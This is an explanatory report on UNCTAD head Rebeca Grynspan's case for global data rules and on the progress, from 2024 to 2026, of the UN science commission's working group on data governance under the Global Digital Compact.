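# Rebeca Grynspan, UNCTAD's science commission and the follow-up of the Global Digital Compact

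## UNCTAD, its science commission and Grynspan's case for global data rules, to September 2024

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is the United Nations body in Geneva that works on trade, investment and technology from the standpoint of developing countries. Its staff also serve as the secretariat of a smaller intergovernmental body, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they asked the commission to set up a working group on data governance. Data governance means the rules, institutions and standards that determine who may collect, hold, share, move and profit from data. Rebeca Grynspan, who became head of UNCTAD in September 2021, had argued for three years that data need global rules and that the UN should take a leading role in making them.

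Grynspan is an economist and a former vice president of Costa Rica, where she also held cabinet posts in housing, finance and economic coordination. Her official UNCTAD biography, *Rebeca Grynspan*, lists later posts as Associate Administrator of the UN Development Programme and, from 2014 to 2021, Secretary-General of the Ibero-American Conference. She is the first woman to lead UNCTAD.

Her title there is also Secretary-General, so she can be confused with António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the whole UN. The head of UNCTAD can give speeches, publish research and direct the staff who write background papers and service meetings, but has no vote. Only member states can adopt a resolution, create a body or accept a rule. Grynspan made the same distinction in *Trade and Development Board, sixty-ninth session* (2022), saying that member states had to be "in the driving seat", while the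 secretariat could offer research, help in building consensus, and technical assistance.

### The commission and its earlier working groups

The commission dates from 1992, when the UN reorganised its economic and social work. It first met in New York in April 1993, according to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*, and has met in Geneva since UNCTAD's staff took over servicing it that July. It sits under the Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's principal organs, and advises both the council and the General Assembly. The council elects the commission's 43 member states for four-year terms, according to the profile *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD)*. Civil society groups are not members but contribute to the discussions.

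The commission holds one session a year. Since 2005 it has also been the focal point for follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), as UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development* describes. WSIS was a pair of UN summits, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, where governments set goals for spreading internet access and argued over who should run the internet. The commission reviews progress toward those goals each year.

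The commission's WSIS work involved it in multi-stakeholder groups long before data governance came up. These groups bring governments together with business, civil society, academia and technical experts. In 2010 the Economic and Social Council asked the commission's chair to form one on improving the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN discussion meeting that came out of the Tunis summit. Twenty-two governments took part, along with invited participants from the other sectors, and in 2012 they agreed on a set of recommendations.

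The commission had less success with "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis text's phrase for a process that would let governments deal, on an equal footing, with international public policy on the internet. Some governments read it as a call for a new intergovernmental body, and others as a description of what existing organisations already do. At the General Assembly's request, the commission's chair convened groups to settle the matter in 2013–14 and 2016–18, but neither could agree on recommendations. Three groups are little evidence for a general rule, but members agreed when the job was to improve an existing forum and failed to agree when the question was who should hold authority. Data governance almost always raises questions of authority.

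### The argument in the 2021 report

Grynspan inherited her case for global data rules from UNCTAD's earlier work. UNCTAD's main study of data, the *Digital Economy Report 2021*, is about cross-border data flows, the movement of data from one country to another, as when a phone in Nairobi sends its location to a server in Ireland. UNCTAD printed the report's overview in July 2021, with a foreword by Grynspan's predecessor, the acting head Isabelle Durant, and released the report on 29 September, within weeks of her arrival.

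The argument starts from the fact that data are non-rival, which means that, unlike grain, they can be used by any number of people at once without being used up. A single record is worth next to nothing, but records become valuable when somebody pools and processes many of them. The pool is often worth more than the sum of its parts, particularly when combined with other data. Raw data also have what UNCTAD calls option value, since people may one day use them to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. But whoever holds data can shut others out by technical or legal means, so a few holders can end up controlling a resource that everyone could share.

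The tools of trade policy also fit data poorly. Trade officials rely on the type, value, origin and destination of what crosses a border, but no official statistics of that sort exist for data flows. Rules of origin, which determine where a product comes from, are hard to apply to data. The definition of "digital trade" in international organisations' handbook on measuring it excludes raw data that move without the sale of a good or service. UNCTAD concluded that data flows are not trade and that governments should not regulate them purely as trade. It also thought it more useful to ask who may access, control and use data than who owns them.

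UNCTAD describes a "data value chain" that runs from collection through storage and analysis to "digital intelligence", the processed product that a company can sell or a government can act on. A developing country that supplies only raw data has to buy back the finished product. In 2021 the United States and China had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, 94 per cent of the previous five years' funding for AI start-ups, and almost 90 per cent of the market value of the largest digital platforms. In the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, one person in five used the internet.

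The UNCTAD secretariat updated some of these numbers in *How to make data work for the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development* (2023), a background note for a meeting of government experts. By 2022, internet use had reached 36 per cent in the least developed countries, against 92 per cent in high-income countries, and the average user in a high-income country used 17 times as much bandwidth as one in a low-income country. Five platforms had raised their combined share of digital advertising spending from 50 to over 70 per cent in seven years.

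These figures show that the capacity to profit from data is concentrated in a few places, but not how much any poor country loses as a result. UNCTAD was careful to write that developing countries "risk" becoming mere suppliers of raw data. It could hardly have claimed more, since nobody can calculate the value of the data leaving a country without official statistics on the flows.

Many governments have tried some form of data localisation, which requires companies to keep citizens' data in the country. UNCTAD treated the motives of privacy, national security and economic development as legitimate, and accepted that some countries may see no other option while no international system exists. But it found no obvious link between where data are stored and where value is created, because storing data locally does not by itself produce the firms and skills that turn data into something worth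 selling. Unilateral limits can also cut local businesses off from larger markets and cheaper inputs, which UNCTAD noted affects small firms most. Each additional set of national rules raises compliance costs and affects other countries. The biggest platforms also have such wide reach that a single government has trouble dealing with them.

### Three models, and a proposal for a UN body

The largest powers also disagree on what good rules would be. UNCTAD distinguished three models, in what it admitted was a somewhat simplified sketch. In the United States the private sector controls data, in China the government does, and the European Union favours control by individuals on the basis of fundamental rights. *The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a student research project on the commission's working group, ties each model to its laws. The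 EU has the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and later acts on data sharing. The United States has no general national framework, only separate privacy laws for sectors such as health, finance and services aimed at children. China has its Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, and one of the world's strictest regimes for sending data abroad.

Most other countries borrow from the American, Chinese and European models. Japan combines strong privacy protection with policies that favour innovation, and several South Asian states have begun drafting privacy frameworks on European lines. By 2021 the three models themselves were becoming less distinct. UNCTAD pointed out that the United States, despite its free-market leanings, had moved to keep some foreign data companies out of its market, while China was hinting at more openness. UNCTAD still feared that the models would harden into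 separate data realms, leaving companies in smaller economies with fewer markets and more obstacles to working across borders.

UNCTAD therefore turned to the UN, where nearly every country has a seat, whereas developing countries have few seats in the regional and global initiatives on data. Several UN bodies, including the commission, already dealt with parts of the subject, but UNCTAD judged existing institutions unfit for the whole of it. Durant wrote in the foreword that the situation "may" call for a new international body, and the overview describes a new institutional framework as "most likely needed". But in the press release for the launch, UNCTAD (2021) proposed a new UN coordinating body outright.

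### What Grynspan said, 2021 to 2024

In a short statement quoted in that release, Grynspan called for global governance of data and for digital public goods. She gave the pandemic as an example of why countries need to share health data, and said digital governance "can no longer be postponed". Her quoted statement did not mention the new body.

In her speech of 25 April 2022, *UNCTAD eCommerce Week 2022* (2022), Grynspan said that the UN "must play a prominent role" and that it "may be necessary" to create a dedicated international coordinating mechanism for data governance and development. She spent most of the speech asking questions about who gains and who loses from digital disruption, who should answer for the side effects, and how markets can stay open when network effects, by which a service grows more useful as more people join it, let the winner take everything. She also said that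 seven companies held more than 90 per cent of the market value of the world's digital platforms, citing the 2021 report. The overview of that report puts the figure at almost 90 per cent and gives it as the share of two countries.

Like Grynspan, Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and a vice president of Google, wanted coordination. He warned at the event that political and technical fragmentation might lie ahead and called for a holistic governance framework (UNCTAD, 2022). A Google executive and the head of a UN development body may well mean different things by such a framework, and those differences would be hard to negotiate.

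Two months later, on 21 June, Grynspan took the report to UNCTAD's governing board. She conceded more to the other side than the report had, calling disagreement about data "understandable" given how much countries differ in their economies, politics and cultures. She also saw conflicts of interest within countries as well as between them. She said a global arrangement should bring together governments, other stakeholders and several disciplines, fully involve all countries, and provide money for those trailing behind. It "might" also need a new coordinating body. She thought the political awareness and the policies already existed but leadership and will were missing, and she asked member states to consider what they wanted UNCTAD to do.

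Grynspan spoke about data governance on 10 May 2023, at the sixth session of UNCTAD's expert group on e-commerce and the digital economy. In UNCTAD's paraphrase (UNCTAD, 2023), she described a system split in three, with some countries relying on the private sector to manage data, others on citizens and others on the state. These are the three models in the 2021 report. Grynspan wanted data "to flow as freely as necessary and possible", a phrase taken from the same report, and a process that was "multilateral, multisectoral and multi-stakeholder".

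The same account includes an example that does not fit easily with the case for global rules. India's government built a public digital infrastructure programme without waiting for such rules, and by UNCTAD's figures it helped open almost 500 million bank accounts and cut the cost of data by 90 per cent. India's size makes it a poor guide for a country of two million people, but the example does suggest that some of the remedy lies in domestic policy, which UNCTAD has never denied.

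On the last day of the session, the member states adopted conclusions, which appear in UNCTAD's *Report of the Intergovernmental Group of Experts on E-commerce* (2023). They called for collaboration on "inclusive global governance of data", with contributions from international organisations including the UN, and took note of the consultations then under way on the Compact. The secretariat had told them of a "possible need" for new platforms to develop balanced data governance, but the agreed text includes no new body or platform.

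By the following spring, Grynspan's speeches no longer included the idea either. On 7 March 2024 she spoke in New York at an informal discussion on the coming Compact, which Sweden and Zambia were steering through negotiations. Grynspan, in *Advancing an inclusive digital economy* (2024), called the Compact "the best chance we've got" and repeated almost word for word the experts' sentence on inclusive governance, which now had the authority of member states behind it. She said that efforts within individual countries were necessary but would not suffice and, in a sharper tone than before, that the market was "too concentrated to ever be able to self-regulate". She still wanted "a new global governance system", but on institutions she only asked whether the existing ones were fit for purpose and how the Compact could benefit from the multi-stakeholder discussions in the science commission.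 The commission's chair, Ana Cristina Amoroso das Neves, had joined by video to speak next.

Five weeks later the commission opened its 27th session in Geneva, with data for development as one of its two main themes. Its members had chosen the theme in March 2023, well before anyone could know what they would be asked to do under the Compact. The background paper, the United Nations' *Data for development* (2024), appeared as a report of the UN Secretary-General but drew on an issues paper by UNCTAD staff, who serve as the commission's secretariat. The report called for a global framework to make national and regional data rules more consistent with one another.

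Grynspan's opening remarks, in UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session*, were less specific. She described data as the "essential oil" behind new technologies and warned that the digital divide, "led by data", could grow wider than ever. She said 37 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2023, though in New York she had said 27. She wanted the commission to be at the forefront of building developing countries' capacity for science and technology policy, and called its session "absolutely key" in the context of the Compact. She did not ask it to negotiate data rules, and nothing in its record up to then suggested it was the right body to do so.

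### Trade agreements and national law as alternatives

There is a serious case that the UN is the wrong venue. Governments that want firm commitments on data already write them into trade agreements, some of which have dispute settlement procedures. Bovarini and colleagues list the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership in its current form, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. eTrade for all's *E-commerce negotiations maintain positive momentum, focus on key issues* describes work by World Trade Organization members, including a small group that took up draft texts on data flows and localisation. Courts and regulators enforce national law, while a UN commission that can only advise has no comparable means of enforcement.

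UNCTAD's first objection to governing data through trade agreements was that they bind only the countries that sign them, and most UN members are not party to the ones that deal with data. Negotiators also tend to meet behind closed doors, with little involvement from anyone outside government, although the outcome affects privacy, policing, taxation and competition. And if much of the data that crosses borders involves no sale, trade law covers only part of the subject. UNCTAD objected less to national law. It wanted an international framework to complement domestic rules and leave countries at different stages of development room for their own policies.

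This case is persuasive about who gets left out but much less so about enforcement. Neither UNCTAD's overview nor Grynspan's speeches of 2022 and 2024 explain how a UN framework would hold the United States or China to anything. UNCTAD acknowledged part of the difficulty in 2021, when it granted that proposing a new international body in an age of populism and competing vested interests "may seem self-defeating". It replied that these same conditions made a new path more essential than ever, which is a reason to want global rules but doesn't explain how to get them. Member states had the chance to choose a venue in May 2023 and declined to. They called for inclusive global governance, but also asked that data policies respect national regulations and international commitments, "including existing trade commitments".

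## The Compact's request and the making of the working group, September 2024 to September 2025

On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they assigned data governance to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (UN CSTD), sixteen months after declining to choose a venue for it. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation, more than ten governments had "broken silence" on the Compact, meaning that they objected before the deadline after which a text counts as agreed. On the day of adoption, Russia and five other states proposed an amendment to the Pact against UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs, but the General Assembly adopted the Pact without it.

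The Compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, spreading the benefits of the digital economy, keeping the digital space open, safe and respectful of human rights, making data governance responsible, equitable and interoperable, and governing AI for the benefit of humanity.

### Paragraphs 48 and 49

Data governance is the fourth objective, and the commission's job is in paragraph 48. Member states first undertake there to promote interoperability between national, regional and international data policies, so that different sets of rules can work together without being identical. They then ask the commission for a working group in which governments and other stakeholders would hold a "comprehensive and inclusive" dialogue on how to govern data, from the national level to the global, where this matters for development. The group is to report on its progress to the General Assembly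 no later than the 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. The report is to include recommendations, which, in the wording on UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*, "may include" four topics:

- fundamental principles of data governance
- ways to make data systems in different countries and regions work together
- how to share the benefits that data bring
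- ways to let data move safely and with trust, both within countries and across borders

This creates few obligations. The group has to hold discussions and report, but its recommendations need not cover any of the four topics. In paragraph 49, which Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* quotes, member states commit only to building on the results, along with the work of other bodies, "in their efforts to pursue common understandings for data governance". They do not promise negotiations, a treaty or a new institution.

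Earlier drafts of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* were more ambitious. The first, in April 2024, invited the commission and the UN Statistical Commission to convene a process that would "develop and agree" common definitions and standards for data. The May draft planned talks in the General Assembly, which would begin in the session opening that September and work toward a "framework for international data governance", with consensus by 2030. In June the negotiators changed "framework" to "arrangements" and allowed the talks to start as late as the 81st session. The United Nations' June draft (2024) included the commission's dialogue as preparation for those talks, which could still have covered common standards and legal liability. The final text kept the dialogue but dropped the talks.

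Nick Ashton-Hart, of the consultancy APCO Worldwide, took part in the Compact negotiations and later joined the working group. In Digital Watch's webinar *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025), he said that the General Assembly "handed us an ocean to boil" because its members couldn't agree on what to do. The drafts support his account. Grynspan had asked that March for "a new global governance system", but governments settled for a discussion in an existing body that can only advise. UNCTAD did gain something, because the final list of topics included sharing the benefits of data, the central question of its 2021 report, which the May and June lists had left out.

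The commission's other tasks under the Compact are minor. In the follow-up chapter of the June draft, governments asked it to consider how better working methods could help it contribute to the Compact, and named it among the participants in a high-level review during the General Assembly's 82nd session. Governments negotiated the Compact's two AI bodies, an International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in the Assembly rather than the commission.

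### Fifty-four members

Choosing the group's members took almost six months. The choice was up to the commission's Bureau, the small committee of member-state representatives that steers its work between sessions. The research institute IISD (2025) reported that the Bureau settled on 27 states and 27 non-state members on 17 March 2025. One Latin American seat was still vacant, and Colombia had taken it by the first meeting.

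| UN regional group | Seats | States |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Djibouti, Egypt, the Gambia, Rwanda, Tanzania |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Oman, the Philippines |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Estonia, Hungary, Romania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador, Peru |
| Western Europe and others | 6 | Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Switzerland, the United States |

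The group includes the United States, China and six EU countries, so all three of the models that UNCTAD described in 2021 are represented. The non-government half has eight members from business, eight from civil society, seven from academia and four from the technical community, which here means bodies such as the Internet Society and the engineers' association IEEE. Employees of Microsoft and Alibaba hold two of the business seats. The civil society members include Anita Gurumurthy, a critic of large technology companies who runs the Indian non-profit IT for Change.

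About thirty international organisations, including the World Trade Organization and the European Commission, take part as observers. Other states and interested groups can also register as observers, and they receive the same documents as members. UNCTAD's staff support the group, but neither they nor Grynspan has a seat in it.

Péter Major of Hungary became chair after consultations in the Bureau. The two vice-chairs are Ambassador Muhammadou Kah of the Gambia, for the states, and Claire Melamed, for the 27 non-state members. Melamed, who heads the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, won an election in which 23 of the 27 voted.

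### The dispute over the terms of reference

The Bureau had proposed terms of reference before the group existed. In the secretariat's revised version of 10 March (UN CSTD, 2025), the optional topics of paragraph 48 had become tasks. The group would "develop fundamental principles" and "propose frameworks" for interoperability. It would also look into data sovereignty and AI, draw up a roadmap for international cooperation, publish a mid-term report, and give priority to the perspectives of developing countries. One of its guiding principles was alignment with the 2030 Agenda, the UN programme containing the 17 Sustainable Development Goals.

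Major opened the first meeting, in Geneva on 1 May 2025, by conceding to the 165 participants that the draft needed adjusting to match paragraph 48. The United States wanted larger changes. According to UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025), its delegates said that data governance belonged at the national level and that the group should share information and build capacity, not formulate universal principles. They would not accept any reaffirmation of the 2030 Agenda or the development goals, but they favoured practical work on interoperability and on understanding one another's rules.

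Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador, Austria and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on the development goals, equity, inclusivity and sustainability. The Gambia and Gurumurthy asked for explicit references to sovereignty, to remedies for power asymmetries, and to data stewardship, the idea that whoever holds data should manage them responsibly on behalf of others. The United States and its critics both appealed to sovereignty, but the Americans meant that no international body should tell a government how to regulate data. The Gambia and Gurumurthy linked sovereignty to correcting imbalances of power, which a poor country can hardly do alone against a foreign platform.

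Anthony Wong, a lawyer in one of the business seats, argued that the group had no authority to amend paragraph 48 because it came from the General Assembly. By the afternoon, members had agreed to stay close to the paragraph, but they did not finish the text.

In the meantime, the secretariat tried to start the substantive work by inviting volunteers on 23 May to help write three papers, on how different fields define data, on data and development, and on ways of classifying data. More than twenty volunteered, but some members objected that the group had not yet agreed on its terms, and Major put the papers on hold. He assured members that all decisions would be based on discussions in the full group. A month later, at Major's request, the secretariat circulated an overview of existing data principles. Consent, transparency, accountability and human rights recurred most often in it.

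The group adopted its terms at the second meeting, on 3–4 July. The mandate in UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025) is one sentence, which cites the General Assembly's resolution "as articulated in Paragraph 48". No one had to reaffirm or give up the development goals, since that paragraph's list of topics ends with "all SDGs". Fundamental principles also remained a possible subject. But the roadmap, the mid-term report and the priority for developing countries were dropped, and the references that the Gambia and Gurumurthy wanted were never added. The result was closer to what Washington wanted, because omissions matter less to a government that wants the group to do less.

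Carl Gahnberg, of the Internet Society, said in the September webinar that many members had hoped to finish the terms in the first afternoon. He still thought them necessary, because without an agreed mandate a member could later reject finished work as out of scope. The drawback, in his view, was that the group had to organise its work along the lines of paragraph 48. The terms also do not settle Wong's argument, made in May, that members should read the paragraph together with everything else in the Compact on data governance.

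### What happens when members disagree

The group works by consensus, so a single objection can keep a recommendation out of its report. In May, Austria, Switzerland and many other members asked for a clause letting the report record divergent views. The United States replied that the group should adopt everything it publishes by consensus, "even summaries of dissent".

If 53 of the 54 members wanted to recommend a common set of data principles and one refused, the recommendation would fail under ordinary consensus. The 53 might then propose a sentence saying that members disagreed, and why. On the American view, that sentence also needs consensus, so the same member could block it, and the report to the General Assembly would not show that anyone had raised the subject.

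Under the rule the group adopted in July, members first try to agree on the substance. If they can't, they try to agree on how to describe their differences. If that also fails, the chair writes a "Chair's note" for the report, laying out the opposing views. Members may comment on the note but not veto it. The note must be balanced and must not present either side "as a majority or minority view". This keeps a lone dissenter from looking isolated, but readers won't be able to tell a 53 to 1 split from an even one.

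Ashton-Hart had sat on one of the commission's earlier groups on enhanced cooperation, which he said failed to agree on a report "because of a couple of sentences". He expected the new rule to prevent a repeat. The notes would appear next to the passages they concern, rather than in an annex that no one reads, and no member would have a reason to hold up the whole report over one point. That may be too hopeful, because the notes are for "specific issues" and the terms otherwise leave consensus in place, so a member could presumably still refuse to adopt the report as a whole. Ashton-Hart answered that such a member would come under heavy pressure to let the chair record the difference instead.

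### Four tracks and their first findings

In July the group also set up four tracks for its work between meetings, one for each topic in paragraph 48. Each has two co-facilitators, one from a government and one from the non-state members. Major and the vice-chairs picked them from more than twenty nominations, and all four government co-facilitators represent developing countries.

| Track | Government | Non-state member | Contributions by September 2025 |
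|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles | Tanzania | Alejandro Saucedo (Zalando, business) | 28 |
| 2. Interoperability | Indonesia | Renata Ávila (Open Knowledge Foundation, civil society) | 31 |
| 3. Sharing benefits | Brazil | Nick Ashton-Hart (APCO Worldwide, business) | 23 |
| 4. Data flows | Ecuador | Wendy Hall (University of Southampton, academia) | 25 |

The co-facilitators sent out questionnaires in August, and the secretariat condensed the answers into four synthesis reports. These record the opinions of a few dozen interested people and organisations, many of them members of the group, and are open to additions.

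The secretariat compared the principles in frameworks as different as the EU's Data Governance Act, the OECD's privacy guidelines and China's data laws. It proposed a baseline of principles centred on people and their rights, which sectors such as health and finance could apply differently. It also listed conflicts between aims that most governments would endorse individually: openness and privacy, sovereignty and the free flow of data, innovation and compliance. Members could probably all accept such a baseline, but the hard part is deciding which principle gives way when two conflict.

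Interoperability drew the most contributions. One question in the questionnaire was how countries can cooperate while each keeps control over its own data and development priorities. Esterhuysen (2025), an observer from the African School on Internet Governance, proposed in *Survey Response* that countries commit to common open standards while running their own systems. When asked for an existing framework that counts as good practice, she could not name one. Other contributors did offer examples, and the synthesis includes approaches that would not make every country's rules the same. It also contains warnings that interoperability could pull data protection down to a lower common standard and that it could entrench dominant companies.

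IT for Change had made both points before governments adopted the Compact. Its essay in Bot Populi (2024) distinguishes technical interoperability, such as common file formats, from interoperability between regulatory systems, which involves political choices about who gains. The essay's example is genetic data. Under an international agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, countries can claim a share of the benefits when others use their plants, animals or microbes. But scientists upload gene sequences to linked public databases that anyone can search anonymously, and drug companies can patent what they develop from those sequences without the country of origin finding out. The example is a good argument against unconditional open access but a weaker one against compatible laws, which could just as well require every database to record where a sequence came from.

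The third track produced the fewest contributions and the least definite findings. Contributors wanted "benefits" to include social, cultural and environmental gains as well as money, and thought intellectual property and data protection rules affect who receives them. The synthesis calls for more empirical research on how the gains from data are distributed. UNCTAD had encountered a similar lack of research in its 2021 report.

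Contributors on data flows pointed to a good deal of existing law: data protection statutes with conditions for transfers abroad, regional schemes, and trade agreements that limit data localisation. They also described problems developing countries face, including fragmented rules, weak infrastructure and unequal power that can make data flows extractive. The remedies included privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow people to analyse data without seeing personal records, and data intermediaries, organisations that manage sharing between those who hold data and those who want to use them.

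### The third meeting and a change of chair

The group discussed the synthesis reports in Geneva on 15–16 September 2025. Ávila, a co-facilitator, had told the webinar a week earlier that she was not convinced by the separate tracks. She said it was often impossible to discuss interoperability, benefits and data flows in isolation, and that the scattered activity was "overwhelming". She was most worried about poorer countries and their non-state members, who had the most at stake but the fewest people to follow the activity.

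Attendance in September partly supports her point. UN CSTD's *List of Participants* (2025) includes eight delegates from the United States and six from Japan, but nobody from Burkina Faso, Djibouti, Egypt or Rwanda, four of the seven African members. Austria is the only other member state missing. One meeting is weak evidence, and governments stay away for many reasons, but Africa is the region where the gap in internet use and digital industry is widest.

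UN CSTD's *Provisional Agenda* (2025) for that meeting still named Major as chair, though he is not on the list of participants. After his death, the Bureau nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization, as interim chair. Patriota knew the work because he had represented Brazil as co-facilitator of the track on sharing benefits. But Brazil had argued in May for the development language that the United States opposed, so any Chair's note on that dispute would come from a diplomat whose government had taken a side.

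## Drafting the report to the General Assembly, October 2025 to December 2026

By September 2025 the working group had views on its four topics but no draft text. On 10 October the co-facilitators of the interoperability track ran an informal online session on two health-sector cases, which Digital Watch describes as partly a way to build trust. Kah (2025), in *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance*, told the commission on 17 November that 64 members and observers had sent submissions. He expected the group to report to the commission's next annual session, on 20–24 April 2026. But a further call for contributions stayed open until 31 January, according to Digital Watch, and members did not have a full draft to discuss until June.

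### Five meetings and a Zero Draft

The fourth meeting took place on 18–19 November 2025. UNCTAD's staff were to present the points of agreement and disagreement in each track, and members would then discuss a plan for the report and a procedure for electing a new chair. According to the UN CSTD agenda, Patriota, the interim chair, was due to lead a discussion of his own track, on sharing benefits.

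The fifth meeting was postponed from February to 2–3 March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, its agenda included an outline of the report and the links between the tracks. The first full version, which diplomats call a zero draft because nobody has negotiated it yet, followed for the sixth meeting on 18–19 June, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. UNCTAD scheduled the seventh meeting for 8–9 September (*7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*) and the eighth for 4–5 November.

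The secretariat had planned at most five meetings. Its draft timetable of March 2025 (CSTD, 2025) allowed until 31 March 2026 for drafting. The group then spent two months on its terms of reference and lost its chair. Even without those delays, the timetable looks optimistic for 54 members who work by consensus.

### Which end of the 81st session?

The Compact's deadline, "no later than" the 81st session, could mean the session's opening in September 2026 or its close a year later. In autumn 2025 the group asked the secretariat to clarify. If the deadline was the opening, the commission would have to approve the report in spring 2026 for the Assembly to have it in time. If it was the close, the commission could take up a draft at its 2027 session and still meet the deadline.

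The secretariat's first timetable followed the strict reading and set 10 September 2026 as the deadline. In practice the group has moved to the looser reading, since it was still working two months later. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* describes the November meeting as another in a series "aimed at preparing the progress report". It is unclear whether members adopted a report there or have sent one to the Assembly.

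The report could plausibly go next to the 2027 session of the commission, which has made data governance a priority theme for 2026–27. But governments are due to review the whole Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If the report arrives in the middle of that year, they will have only a few months to decide what to do with it.

In December 2025 the Assembly also completed its twenty-year review of WSIS, whose follow-up overlaps with the Compact's. It asked the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which UN agencies coordinate their digital work, for a joint implementation roadmap to make that work more coherent. UNCTAD chaired the agencies' discussion of the request on 10 February 2026 (UNGIS, 2026). UNCTAD's staff therefore help coordinate the wider follow-up as well as support the working group.

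In March 2026, without waiting for the UN, China launched the World Data Organization in Beijing to build industry consensus across different national data policies and lower the cost of complying with them. It has more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities and financial institutions, according to South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries. A body of willing members can move faster than the working group, but countries outside it have no say, which is also UNCTAD's old objection to trade agreements.

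### Whose data, and on what terms

In January, Gurumurthy (2026) argued in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* that the group would overlook power if it treated its four topics separately. Whether a country gains from its data depends on who collects them, who pools them and who controls their reuse, and these questions come up in every track. For example, if the track on data flows recommends free movement, little is left to bargain with in the track on benefits.

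She used submissions from other members and observers to show that the same disagreements recur. One is whether rights over data belong only to individuals. Canada relied on strong protection of personal information. Finland relied on letting people decide where their data go, which it expected would also reduce the dominant platforms' control. Iran, an observer, argued that societies also have rights over the data they produce collectively. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, wanted safeguards for indigenous communities that do not depend on individual consent.

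Individual consent does leave some people unprotected. A buyer with enough soil readings from farmers who agreed to share them can estimate the harvests of neighbours who never agreed. Iran's remedy is also risky, because a government that claims to represent society in decisions about data can use the data against its citizens. Bovarini and colleagues describe how states used the Covid-19 pandemic to expand surveillance through contact tracing and location data.

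Members disagree more about cross-border data flows. Canada seeks binding clauses in trade agreements against data localisation and restrictions on data flows, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society objected to forced localisation because the internet's architecture is designed mainly for connectivity. Indonesia and Tanzania wanted countries to think carefully before integrating, and to invest first in their own infrastructure and data industries. The South Centre argued that governments should keep localisation as a tool for privacy, security and economic reasons.

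Daniel Rangel of Rethink Trade, an advocacy group, argued that the exceptions in trade agreements do not guarantee a government's right to regulate. He pointed out that negotiators modelled them on the general exceptions in older World Trade Organization agreements. Gurumurthy would remove data flows from trade negotiations altogether. She proposed "data flows with data rights", meaning that data could cross borders for stated purposes and under conditions that protect communities as well as individuals.

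The International Chamber of Commerce called the choice between data flows and national control a "false dichotomy", because governments can recognise one another's rules as adequate while keeping their own. Bovarini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by breaking sovereignty into the interests behind it, such as security, privacy and income from data. A ministry worried about privacy may need encryption, while one that wants income needs a better contract, and neither necessarily needs to keep the data in the country. This approach helps separate disputes that only look alike, but it is much less useful when a government and a foreign company want the same income.

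### The case for technical standards

Agreement is most likely on technical interoperability, such as common file formats. Derechos Digitales supported it as a way to break monopolies and widen access to knowledge, but had serious concerns about "legal interoperability" between national laws. It feared that such arrangements would lead to a lower common standard, import criteria from the economies that already profit most from data, and leave developing countries less room to regulate differently. The United States had also favoured practical work on interoperability in May 2025. The two have very different motives, but they could probably accept some of the same recommendations.

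After the group's first meetings, member states asked for examples from working projects, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) held a workshop for them on 20 February 2026. ODET (2026) reported that barriers between ministries in one country can matter as much as barriers at the border. A Brazilian institute has spent two decades combining records on deforestation, rivers and land use in the Amazon, and much of that work is reconciling formats that keep changing. Participants in an earlier consultation said that the South African government publishes almost all its documents as PDFs and routinely refuses requests for machine-readable formats, despite national mandates. Common standards would help with both problems and would not require agreement on who should profit from data.

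Gurumurthy countered that technical standards alone could also concentrate data in companies, citing a 2022 study for the European Parliament's research service. Linnet Taylor, an academic member from Tilburg University, similarly wanted public bodies to be able to restrict access to data that should remain under public control. Hospitals that adopt a common format can still refuse to open their records to private firms, but a poor health system that depends on a firm's software may not be able to.

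Her practical remedy, "bounded openness", combines shared technical standards with legal limits on reuse, and is closer to the narrow case than her criticism of it suggests. Her larger proposals, which include a global "data constitutionalism" and weaker trade-secret protection for datasets, have little chance in a group where the United States can withhold consensus. She was largely right about the tracks, and Ávila had made much the same complaint in September. The March agenda at least gave members a place to discuss it.

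### Counting words

Gurumurthy chose which submissions to quote, so readers cannot tell from her account how common each view was. Bovarini and colleagues used a cruder but broader method, listing the twenty most prominent words in the submissions to each track. They covered 67 submissions on principles, 64 on interoperability, 58 on benefits and 62 on data flows.

| Track | Submissions | Some of the top twenty words, with rank |
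|---|---|---|
| Principles | 67 | privacy (8), rights (16), accountability (20) |
| Interoperability | 64 | standards (6), technical (7), legal (20) |
| Sharing benefits | 58 | platform (2), medical (7), insurance (8), meteorological (9) |
| Data flows | 62 | trust (7), privacy (12), regulation (20) |

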